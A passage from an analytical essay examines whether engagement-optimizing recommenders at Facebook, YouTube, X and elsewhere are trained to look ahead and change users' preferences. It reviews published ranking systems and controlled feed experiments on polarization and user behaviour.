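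It also misses effects that reach both groups. If a party posts more attacks because the new ranker rewards them, users in the control group see those posts too. The comparison then understates the effect, so the August 2018 tests could easily have missed much of what the Polish party described. Narayanan makes this point more generally about harms to society, such as damage to democracy, which affect everyone in the experiment and people outside it.

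A Facebook experiment shows how a company can optimize for engagement by choosing between versions of a ranker. By Narayanan's account, the company trained a model on user surveys in early 2021 to recognize posts that were "bad for the world" and rank them lower. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Employees made that choice to protect the number of app openings, and the ranker itself did not have to seek more of them.

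### Goals that belong to a group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a company can literally be an agent. On this view, calling the company an optimizer need not be shorthand for saying that certain managers are. They define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motivations that specify how things should be, and can act on the two together. A company can meet this definition through its procedures. At Facebook, internal metrics represented the state of the platform, targets specified the desired state, and launch decisions changed the ranker to move the platform toward it.

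List and Pettit also argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose three executives agree to release a new ranker only if it raises engagement and keeps feed quality acceptable.

| | Raises engagement? | Quality acceptable? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Executive 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

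The majority answers are inconsistent even though each executive's answers are consistent. If the company votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it releases the ranker although two of its three executives think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that treats all people alike and all questions alike can avoid such conflicts in every case. To act consistently, a group must sometimes override what most of its members think about a question. Large companies do something similar when one team judges engagement, another judges quality, and a launch rule combines their answers.

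Whether a company counts as an agent affects who can be held responsible. List and Pettit discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish. If only individuals can be responsible, a company can be organized so that nobody is. List and Pettit argue that a company itself can be responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge them, and controls which one it takes.

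The theory fits the 2018 change quite well, since many teams contributed to a result that none of them seems to have wanted. It adds less to an account of spring 2020, when one identifiable person decided against a wider fix. It also doesn't show that the ranker is merely a tool, because List and Pettit's definition concerns how a system functions and so can apply to software as well as companies.

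### Trials and regulators in 2026

The 2026 cases over addictive design concern the companies' conduct and products, and they have not settled who chose any ranker's objective. The most relevant evidence comes from the first trial, in Los Angeles, where jurors saw a document in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave his "stretch goal" as getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Another document projected that average use would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle's *Takeaways* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged that Instagram used to have targets for time but denied that these later "milestones" were goals. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*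 (2026). The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with nearly every US state in August for up to $18 billion. The second Los Angeles case ended on November 2, when Snap, the last defendant, settled two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). The European Commission has so far issued only preliminary findings on addictive design, against TikTok in February and, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), against Meta in July. On November 6 it added a preliminary finding about TikTok's recommender. Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* reports that regulators want the company to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos. In demanding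 this, the regulators treat the objective as TikTok's to change. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

### What nobody at the company chose

A defender of the agent view can grant that Facebook chose the weights but deny that it chose their effects. The weights could lead political parties to attack each other more without any employee having decided that they should, or even having foreseen it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had grown too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had "never really figured out" why engagement declined in the first place.

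This reply is good for the first months of 2018 but weaker for later. By April 2020 the company had read its researchers' reports, tested a remedy on two kinds of content and turned down a wider one. By then it met most of Ashton's conditions for intent, since it had alternatives and could foresee from the reports that keeping the boost would keep spreading false and divisive posts. It is less clear whether the company benefited from that result, which Ashton also requires. Zuckerberg wanted to keep the comments and shares, and would presumably have been happy to get them from kinder posts. The spread of false and divisive posts therefore looks more like a side effect the company knowingly accepted than something it aimed for.

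Another reply is that the company may not know how its ranker gets its results. Narayanan, whose account otherwise supports the company view, thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their algorithms. He attributes this partly to their wish to be neutral about content and their assumption that the algorithm is the best guide to what people want, which lead them to avoid deciding what should do well. He adds that companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but little human knowledge of what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking.

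*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a similar attitude among employees. In a presentation from May 2018, one employee asked whether ranking was good and answered "Probably", adding that even the question felt "slightly blasphemous". The employee had extensive evidence that usage dropped as soon as Facebook switched ranking off. Employees had much less insight into why a particular post ranked where it did, and one lamented the loss of an internal tool that used to explain it.

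The company can be the optimizer without understanding the mechanism. A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk can raise a herd's yield without knowing any genetics. But if the cows also become lame, the farmer wasn't breeding for lameness. Similarly, Facebook's tests and launches are evidence that the company pursued engagement, but not that it pursued whatever changes in people happened to raise engagement, unless someone there had noticed those changes and kept a ranker because of them.

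### One system or two

"The company" and "the algorithm" are often answers to different questions. Facebook's feed came to favor comments over video because executives were worried about falling interaction, but no executive could explain why a particular user saw a particular argument about immigration one morning. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) notes in testimony that 100 available items have more than 10¹⁵⁶ possible orders. People can choose a rule for ranking them, but applying it billions of times a day requires software.

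The company also passes the counterfactual adaptation test in cases where the ranker alone does not. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model because the strong version led people to open the app less often. The company would presumably have kept that version if visits had not fallen. For return visits, then, the agent is a larger system that includes the model, the experiments and the people who act on them.

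Russell can accept most of this, since he never claimed that the ranker chose its own objective. He disagrees more sharply with defenders of the company view about what would happen if a company's intentions improved but its metric stayed the same. If the company's goals explain the feed, better goals should improve it, but if training toward engagement explains it, they will make little difference until someone changes the metric or the training.

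The Facebook case lends some support to both sides. In 2018 the company said it wanted to improve people's well-being, and it accepted that they would spend less time on the site, but its ranking formula still rewarded outrage. In 2020 employees reduced one term of that formula for civic and health posts, and less false content spread. The change worked because it altered what the ranker was optimizing, but it was limited to two categories and a few countries because Zuckerberg did not want to lose engagement.

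## Whether deployed rankers are trained to look past the next click

Russell's argument requires a ranker that learns from what users do later, not only from how they respond to the current item. Papers by YouTube engineers show that the company has used such systems since at least 2019. But the published examples look only hours or days ahead, and several other large platforms have described rankers that combine predictions of single reactions.

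### Short-term predictions with tuned weights

X's published model is myopic because it predicts how a user will react to one post at a time. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) write in *Learned Ranking Function* that most deployed systems likewise use a hand-designed formula to combine predictions of behavior. Their examples are Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. Engineers there set the formula's weights by automated search, such as Bayesian optimization, in which software tries some weights, models how the results depend on them, and uses that model to choose which weights to try next.

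A ranker of this kind can account for long-term effects only through its weights, such as the reply weights that an A/B test of return visits might favor. In a 2023 paper on user retention, Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou gave their search an explicitly long-term target, using reinforcement learning to shorten the time before users return to the app. But a fixed weight applies to everyone, so tuning it can favor habits that many people share without finding the video that would change a particular user.

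### YouTube's REINFORCE system

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube model that selects candidate videos from millions. Each recommended video earns a reward based on what the user does with it, or zero if she doesn't click. The model learns to maximize the total reward over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video also gets credit for what she watches later in that period.

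Gwern gave this system as an example of an agent replacing a tool, but it was only one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw them.

According to a 2019 New York Times report, Chen said in a talk that the system could lead users toward a "different state". "State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning. In Chen's paper it is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the videos a user has watched, along with details such as the device and the time, so it changes with every video. Leading users to a different state could therefore mean no more than getting them to watch something outside their usual topics, and the remark is not necessarily an admission that YouTube was changing people.

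The technical reading doesn't fully remove the worry. The paper describes the state as the model's estimate of the user's evolving interests, and training rewards the model for reaching states in which people watch more, whether because they discovered a channel or because they acquired a new taste.

Most of the paper is about a different problem, which is that the model learns from logs that other recommenders produced. If those recommenders mostly showed popular videos, a naive learner copies them. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each logged choice by

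π(video | state) / β(video | state),

where π is the probability that the new model would choose the video and β is the estimated probability that the older recommenders would. If the older ones chose a video 1% of the time and the new one would choose it 2% of the time, its logged results count double.

In a live test this correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not change significantly. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a page of videos rather than a single one, raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each version became the control for the next, so these effects can't be added together. They also don't measure the benefit of looking ahead, because the control and the test model always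 used the same reward.

### A myopic ranker against a long-horizon one

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) made the comparison that Chen's tests left out, using the model that ranked videos on YouTube's homepage. The production version was myopic and scored each video partly by the immediate engagement it was predicted to bring. The researchers replaced only that prediction with an estimate of engagement over an undisclosed number of days. They kept the same network design and the same inputs, which described the user's history, past responses and fixed attributes.

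The new model learned the value of a clicked video from this target:

engagement with the video + discounted value of the user's next homepage visit,

where the value of the next visit is the average predicted value of the videos on that page, weighted by how likely she is to click each one. Because that predicted value includes the visit after that, the estimate reaches further ahead than a single visit.

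People return to the homepage at irregular times, so the researchers discounted future engagement by elapsed time rather than by number of visits. Engagement at time t₂ is weighted by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) relative to engagement at t₁, where c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.5 and c one day, a minute of viewing a week later would count as much as 1/128 of a minute now.

For three weeks, a small share of users got the long-horizon ranker. They consistently spent more time engaged than users who got the myopic one, and the difference was statistically significant.

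This is close to the audit suggested earlier, in which a company trains a second version without the later rewards. It is the best evidence from a real platform that a ranker can learn something useful about the later effects of its choices, which Freitas-Groff doubted. Ie and colleagues compared how long people watched, but not what the two rankers showed them. The long-horizon ranker may have succeeded by testing what a user likes, or by recommending the first video of a good series. The paper mentions probing a user's interests as one reason to give up some engagement now.

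### Notifications at Facebook

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's software for applying reinforcement learning to its products. Facebook said at the time that it had used the software internally for a year, including to send more "meaningful" notifications. According to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook open sources reinforcement learning toolkit Horizon* (2018), the notification system received a reward when a user responded to an alert and a penalty when the user did not.

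In a live test, the learned policy at first performed about as well as the older system, which did not use reinforcement learning, and outperformed it after being retrained daily on data it had generated itself. This doesn't show that looking ahead helped, because the two systems also differed in their learning method. A bandit, which doesn't look ahead, might also have improved if it had been retrained daily on its own data.

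Horizon includes a tool that could help settle the question by fitting a model of how the system's actions change the user's recorded state and how that state affects the reward. If no part of the state both depends on the actions and predicts the reward, the task is a bandit problem, and planning ahead has no value.

Passing that check would still be weak evidence that a system tries to change users' preferences. For example, the number of alerts a user has received today depends on the system's actions and probably predicts whether she will respond to another. A policy that waits until evening because she is tired of alerts is looking ahead, but it is not trying to change what she wants.

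### YouTube's learned ranking function

Wu and colleagues describe a more recent YouTube system. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Other models still predict immediate behavior, such as clicks and watch time. A small neural network, trained to maximize long-term satisfaction, combines those predictions in place of a hand-designed formula. The network also receives information about the user, such as demographics, and the video, such as its topic.

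The network scores each video by

P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × (future reward after a click − future reward after leaving).

The subtraction matters because someone who leaves the page may come back later through the homepage or search. Suppose her expected future reward is 6 if she leaves without clicking:

| | P(click) | P(leave) | Future reward after a click | Score | Score if leaving is worth 0 |
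|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Video 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 9 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

Video 1 ranks above video 2 only when the system accounts for her return. YouTube tried setting the value of leaving to zero, so that the ranker maximized only the reward from its own page. The watch page's contribution to the company's metric rose by 0.2%, but the metric for the whole platform fell by 0.46%.

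The first version improved long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the previous formula in a test lasting about a week. A better model of how people scan a list of videos then added 0.66%. The larger gain therefore came from predicting clicks better, and the 0.21% reflects both a longer horizon and a more flexible ranking function.

The reward here is users' satisfaction with what they watch. That may well be safer than rewarding viewing time, but it doesn't remove the incentive that Russell described, because a ranker can raise future satisfaction by finding better videos or by making people easier to satisfy.

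The network has only about ten thousand parameters, which is tiny by current standards. That limits how finely it can adapt to a person, but it is still easily large enough to learn that a certain topic tends to bring a certain group of people back. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to polarize users using only counts of posts and clicks.

### Reinforcement learning without a long horizon

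Some newer recommenders generate item identifiers piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words. Their builders often use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training, which could suggest that these systems look further ahead than older ones.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that the best-known recommenders trained with reinforcement learning do not optimize long-term reward. In Kuaishou's OneRec and a similar system called OxygenREC, they write, this training makes the generator agree with the ranker, which serves as the reward model. If that ranker predicts only the next reaction, the generator learns to produce items that will get a good next reaction. The paper makes a similar point about OneRec-Think, whose reinforcement learning mostly directs a language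 model's reasoning toward predicting the user's next interaction.

The distinction is sound, even though Matveev and colleagues have a rival method to promote. Reinforcement learning can maximize any reward, including an immediate one, so training a ranker with it doesn't by itself show that the ranker has an incentive to change its users.

The paper's own method, developed mostly at the Russian internet company VK, does look ahead, but only within one music-listening session. A like earns 1 point and a complete play earns 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The state is the user's history of tracks and responses. In offline tests on a public dataset, the method's estimated reward per session was higher than that of models trained to predict the next track. The paper reports no live test.

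One variant uses a model of the user to simulate how she would respond to each candidate track and to the tracks that might follow, then recommends the one with the highest predicted total. The YouTube systems above learn which videos tend to have good results, but they don't simulate those results each time they choose. This variant therefore comes much closer to the idea of an agent that selects among outputs by representing their consequences.

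### From an incentive to a learned behavior

A long horizon creates an incentive to change users, but several things can keep a ranker from learning to act on it. One is that the horizons are short compared with the time that the changes people worry about would take.

| System | What the state contains | How far ahead training looks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube candidates | Summary of watched videos, plus context | 4–10 hours |
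| Ie and colleagues, YouTube homepage test | User's history, responses and fixed attributes | An undisclosed number of days, discounted by time |
| Wu and colleagues, YouTube ranking | Short-term predictions, user context, video features | Logs from the past few days; undisclosed discount |
| Matveev and colleagues, offline music test | Tracks played and responses | One session, γ = 0.9 |

Suppose a video reduces viewing by two minutes tonight but starts a habit that adds one minute on every following day. Within three days it has increased total viewing, but a learner that counts only the next ten hours includes the loss and none of the gain. The music recommender's discount factor has a similar effect. In the weak version of the two-item example, B has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.91, so at 0.9 the learner would show A.

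Training on old logs is another obstacle. All three YouTube systems credit a video with what happened next under the recommenders that produced the data, and those recommenders may not have taken advantage of the change in the user. In the original version of the example, suppose the old recommender sometimes showed B regardless of what the user had seen. Starting a new user with B instead of A loses 0.1 expected clicks at first, but gains 0.3 if the old recommender showed her B again later, because she then clicks with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. In the logs, starting with B therefore leads to more clicks on average only if the chance of such a repeat was above one in three.

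Retraining can overcome this obstacle. Once a new ranker shows B more often, the next set of logs contains more repeats, and B's estimated value rises. YouTube's learned ranking function trains continuously on recent data from its own choices and occasionally moves a random video to the top, so it can learn such effects more easily than a model trained once on old logs.

Noise is harder to assess from outside. If users' viewing time over the next few hours has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, each of two videos must be shown about 29,000 times before a one-minute difference in their effects on that viewing time is twice its standard error. Only popular videos are shown that often, although a model can pool what it learns about similar videos. The homepage test suggests that YouTube had enough data to learn some later effects, but it doesn't show whether these included changes in taste.

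### Recommenders designed to pursue goals

Builders of the systems above generally describe them as ways to rank or select items. Some researchers now propose recommenders designed as agents, built from language models that plan, use other software and remember earlier conversations. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from "models that rank" to "systems that pursue goals". It counts roughly 30 papers on such recommenders in 2024 and 90 in 2025, but notes that many of the systems still output a ranked list.

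*The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) gives the example of a customer planning a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The system asks about colors and diets and learns that the food must be gluten-free. It then sends separate agents to find cakes and decorations, and another to check that everything fits together. When the customer asks for a bigger cake, the system revises the plan and keeps the food gluten-free. Calling this a tool that outputs predictions would misdescribe what its builders want it to do.

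Using agents doesn't always improve recommendations. The paper's pilot study used Amazon data to predict a customer's next item. On representative samples, no alternative beat a single call to a language model on one measure without doing worse on another. Groups of agents were useful mainly for customers with very varied histories. The paper concludes that designers should use agents only where the improvement justifies the added cost, delay and risk.

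"Agentic" in this literature also means something different from what Russell had in mind. Lin and colleagues grade recommenders from level 0, a passive ranker, to level 6, a hypothetical society of agents. The grade depends on planning, memory, interaction and adaptation, not on how far ahead the reward extends. A feed ranker trained to bring people back for months could therefore get a low grade. The party planner is graded near the top even though it may have no incentive to change the customer, since its goal is to plan the party she asked for.

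The proposals also fit shopping better than feeds. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) considers assistants that deal with platforms on a user's behalf, for example by comparing laptops across several shops and buying one. Sun expects feeds of videos, music and news to keep serving people directly, because an assistant can filter videos for a user but cannot enjoy them for her.

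## Whether feeds change what users want

A ranker can gain later engagement by changing people only if its feed does change them. Researchers can test that part of Russell's argument without knowing how a company trains its ranker, by giving some people a different feed and measuring the effects. Some studies measure exposure, meaning what people see. Others measure behavior, such as time spent and accounts followed, or attitudes, such as feelings toward a political party. Hardly any measure preferences in the sense relevant to preference shift, meaning what someone would choose if she already knew what was on offer.

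Most of the large experiments are about politics. They usually measure affective polarization, the extent to which people like their own party and dislike the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer" and take the gap between the two ratings.

### Facebook and Instagram without a ranker

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments on consenting adult users in the United States. One experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), ran from September 24 to December 23. It compared people who kept the ranked feed with people randomly assigned to a chronological one.

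*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and content from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People with chronological feeds also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, liked and commented less, and spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube.

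The two groups showed no significant difference in affective polarization, polarization over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third.

The sample was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The experiment is therefore evidence against large effects within three months, but it would easily have missed very small ones.

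Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggest that the change to people's feeds may have been too brief, that people had already been using these platforms for years, or that people get political information from many other places. Iyer also suggests that the friends of people with chronological feeds still had ranked ones, so posts the ranker encouraged those friends to write could still appear in chronological feeds.

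### The dispute over the control group

The ranked feed in this experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the News Feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. In another dataset from Meta, covering more than a thousand news sources, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021.

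Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the usual ranker's share would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's, since 0.591/0.76 is about 0.78. The right correction is probably smaller, because the changes came almost six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so combining their figures gives only a rough estimate.

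Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers stood by their conclusions but agreed that the results applied only to the ranker Facebook was using at the time. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not widely discussed them. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over this kind of research, says the measures were meant to reduce polarization and objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned them.

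The dispute is mostly about exposure, but it also weakens the null result on attitudes. If the measures made the ranked feed less polarizing than usual, the experiment's comparison with the chronological feed could have missed an effect that the ordinary ranker has.

### Switching X's ranker on and off

Switching a ranker off may not undo its earlier effects on people, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching it on and switching it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The table gives the effects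 of switching feeds, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
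| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching to the ranked feed are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching away from it are. The Facebook experiment tested only switching away from a ranked feed, so its null result doesn't rule out that the ranking had changed people's opinions before the experiment.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while using the ranked feed. They sampled both feeds from some participants and found that the ranked feed showed more conservative content, more posts by political activists, and less than half as many posts from news outlets. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after a user returned to the chronological feed. The researchers estimated that the chronological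 feeds of people who had tried the ranked feed would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. The share who followed any conservative account differed by 3.7 percentage points between the two groups, or about ten people. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react to ranking differently from those who hadn't. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other observed traits, but they acknowledge they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

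Policy priorities are closer to preferences than most of the outcomes in these experiments, because they concern what people want the government to do. But someone who sees more posts about inflation may rank it higher because she has learned that prices are rising. Following an activist is similarly ambiguous, since a user may have always wanted to follow such an account and only now found one.

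The ranker could probably have caused this lasting effect without any incentive to do so. X's 2023 formula, like its current one, weighted predicted reactions to single posts. Such a ranker shows a user an activist's post because she is likely to react to it now. If she then follows the activist, that side effect shapes her feed for months. X's engineers may still have favored such effects if they chose among versions of the ranker by how often people returned.

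### Replacing the ranker

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested rankers that no platform had built. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items of each feed on Facebook, X and Reddit and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The study covered 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives:

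- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties.
- A fourth replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.
- A fifth added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics.

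Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which included a narrowing of the gap on the 100-point thermometer by about 1.5 points. Only the second and fifth rankers had significant effects on their own, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

The pooled effect is just below what the Facebook experiment could detect, so the two studies don't contradict each other. It is also fragile, because Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance and the polarization result was significant only at the 5% level. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, at least one would still reach that level about 40% of the time. The result is more believable because an earlier experiment found something similar. According to Stray and colleagues, Piccardi and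 colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move polarizing posts lower in people's X feeds, and the gap between the parties narrowed by 2.1 points in ten days.

The effects on behavior are statistically firmer and bear more directly on whether rankers have learned to maximize engagement. The new rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The increase is evidence that X's own ranker had not learned a very effective way to shape users to spend as much time as possible, since outsiders did better while changing the feed only on desktop computers. The evidence is limited because X's formula rewards likes, replies and other reactions as well as time, so a ranker could do well on that formula without maximizing time.

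Stray and colleagues also asked about people's recent experiences on the platforms. An index of their answers got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, with the largest drops for the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. People may therefore like a feed less even if it makes them less hostile.

### Evidence from YouTube and Twitter

Several other studies measure what rankers show people but provide little evidence of lasting changes in what people want. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied YouTube with "counterfactual bots", automated accounts used to estimate what a viewer would have seen if she had behaved differently. Gauthier and colleagues list this study among those that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. Bots are useful for measuring exposure because they have no tastes of their own to affect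 the comparison, but this also means researchers can't use them to measure changes in taste.

Liu and colleagues (2025) gave real people a simulated YouTube with altered recommendations and found that short exposure had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues caution that the results of such laboratory studies may not carry over to the platforms people normally use. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said about the posts. Stray and colleagues report that users felt angry or sad when they saw the political tweets it recommended. This finding, like the mismatch with users' values described earlier, doesn't show whether the ranking changed what users want.

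### Amazon's "barrier to exit"

Research on tastes outside politics relies mostly on old ratings. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed measuring "barrier to exit", the effort a user must make before a recommender detects a change in her preferences. They tried the measure on MovieLens, a film recommender run by a university. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon's book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

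The measure starts with a user's score for a category, such as thrillers, in each period:

score = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … ,

where r is the rating she gave a book and m, between 0 and 1, is how well the book fits the category. If she gives 5 stars to a book that fits perfectly and 4 to one that half fits, her score is 5 + 2 = 7. Her normal range runs from two standard deviations below her recent average to two above it. She counts as having changed her preference if her score rises above this range and later drops below it, and her barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If those were 7, 6 and 4, her barrier is 17. If she had dropped out of the range after a single period at 7, it would be 7.

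Rystrøm found that the average barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years, after controlling for how many books people rated and for differences between users and categories. The trend is highly statistically significant, but it covers an unusual group. The full dataset has about 51 million ratings by some 15 million users. About 350,000 of them had rated more than 20 books, and only 50,626 had changed their preferences by this definition. Rystrøm puts that at about 0.1% of the total, though 50,626 out of 15 million is closer to 0.3%. This group excludes casual customers and anyone whose preferences never changed, so a reader whom the recommender had completely locked into thrillers would have no barrier score.

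The ratings are also a weak proxy for what Amazon's recommender uses. Rystrøm notes that it probably learns mostly from browsing and purchases, and that people rate books on Amazon partly to advise other customers. He concludes that he has no "smoking gun" for preference manipulation. The study also has no comparison group. Amazon's catalog and customers changed enormously over those twenty years, and the barrier might have grown just as fast if the recommender had shown everyone the same books.

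In an older MovieLens study that Rystrøm discusses, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) compared users who followed the recommendations with users who ignored them. The films shown to users became slightly less diverse over time, but the narrowing was smaller for those who followed the recommendations. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who followed the recommendations may have had broader tastes to begin with. Still, if the recommendations caused most of the narrowing, one would expect the opposite result.

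### Whether users become more predictable

Rystrøm's study partly responded to the idea that companies shape people's behavior to predict it, which is close to Russell's argument. But a barrier score measures how slowly a change in someone's ratings registers, and a person can change slowly and still be hard to predict. None of the experiments above measured predictability either, so none of them tested Russell's specific claim that feeds make users more predictable.

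A fair test of whether feeds make users more predictable would assign people at random to different feeds for many months and then show everyone the same random mix of posts. Researchers would fit the same kind of model to an equal amount of data from each group and compare how well the models predicted new clicks. An improvement in a platform's predictions isn't enough evidence, because predictions also improve when the platform collects more data on someone who stays the same.

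They could express the result in bits of uncertainty per post,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a click. Consider again the user who clicks on half of all political posts and the one who clicks on 90% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. The uncertainty is 1 bit for the first user and 0.47 for the second. Since someone who never clicks would score zero, the researchers would also need to compare how many clicks a well-chosen feed could get from each group.

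### Fast reactions and slow change

Critics of the null results often say that the experiments were too short, which could matter a great deal. Stray and colleagues estimate that US affective polarization rose by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. Even if ranked feeds had caused all of that rise at a steady rate, which is implausible, removing the ranker for three months would prevent a rise of only 0.15 points. That is a tenth of the effect that Stray and colleagues needed thousands of participants to detect.

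By the same arithmetic, six months of the slow trend would come to 0.3 points, but the new rankers moved people by 1.5, so this result doesn't look like that trend in reverse. Piccardi and colleagues found a slightly larger effect in ten days. If a feed's influence built up steadily, six months should have produced a far larger effect than ten days did. The comparison is rough because the two studies changed feeds in different ways, but it suggests that both mainly measured how people react to what they have read recently.

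Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment lasted long enough for the effects to settle, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. That may be a good estimate of how long people take to change how much they use a platform, but it is weaker evidence about political attitudes, and weaker still about tastes or habits that form over years. In University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the researchers who ran the X experiment suggest that views on current issues may shift within weeks while party identity takes much longer.

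In both the X experiment and Stray's, people answered the surveys while they still had their assigned feeds. A changed preference should last after the old feed returns, whereas a reaction to recent posts should fade. The accounts that people had followed on X are the best evidence of a lasting effect, but the platform stores that list, so it can last even if the user's tastes haven't changed.

A bigger gap is that the experiments focused on politics, so they could miss changes in tastes and habits. Someone could lose her patience for long articles, or start reaching for her phone whenever she is bored, without changing her opinion of either party. The experiments measured time spent only under the assigned feed, so they didn't test whether people who had spent months with a ranker would use a plain feed differently from people who had not. There is fairly good evidence that feeds shift opinions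 on current issues, at least on X in 2023, but the evidence on tastes and habits is too weak to support either Russell or his critics.

### Testing what training selected for

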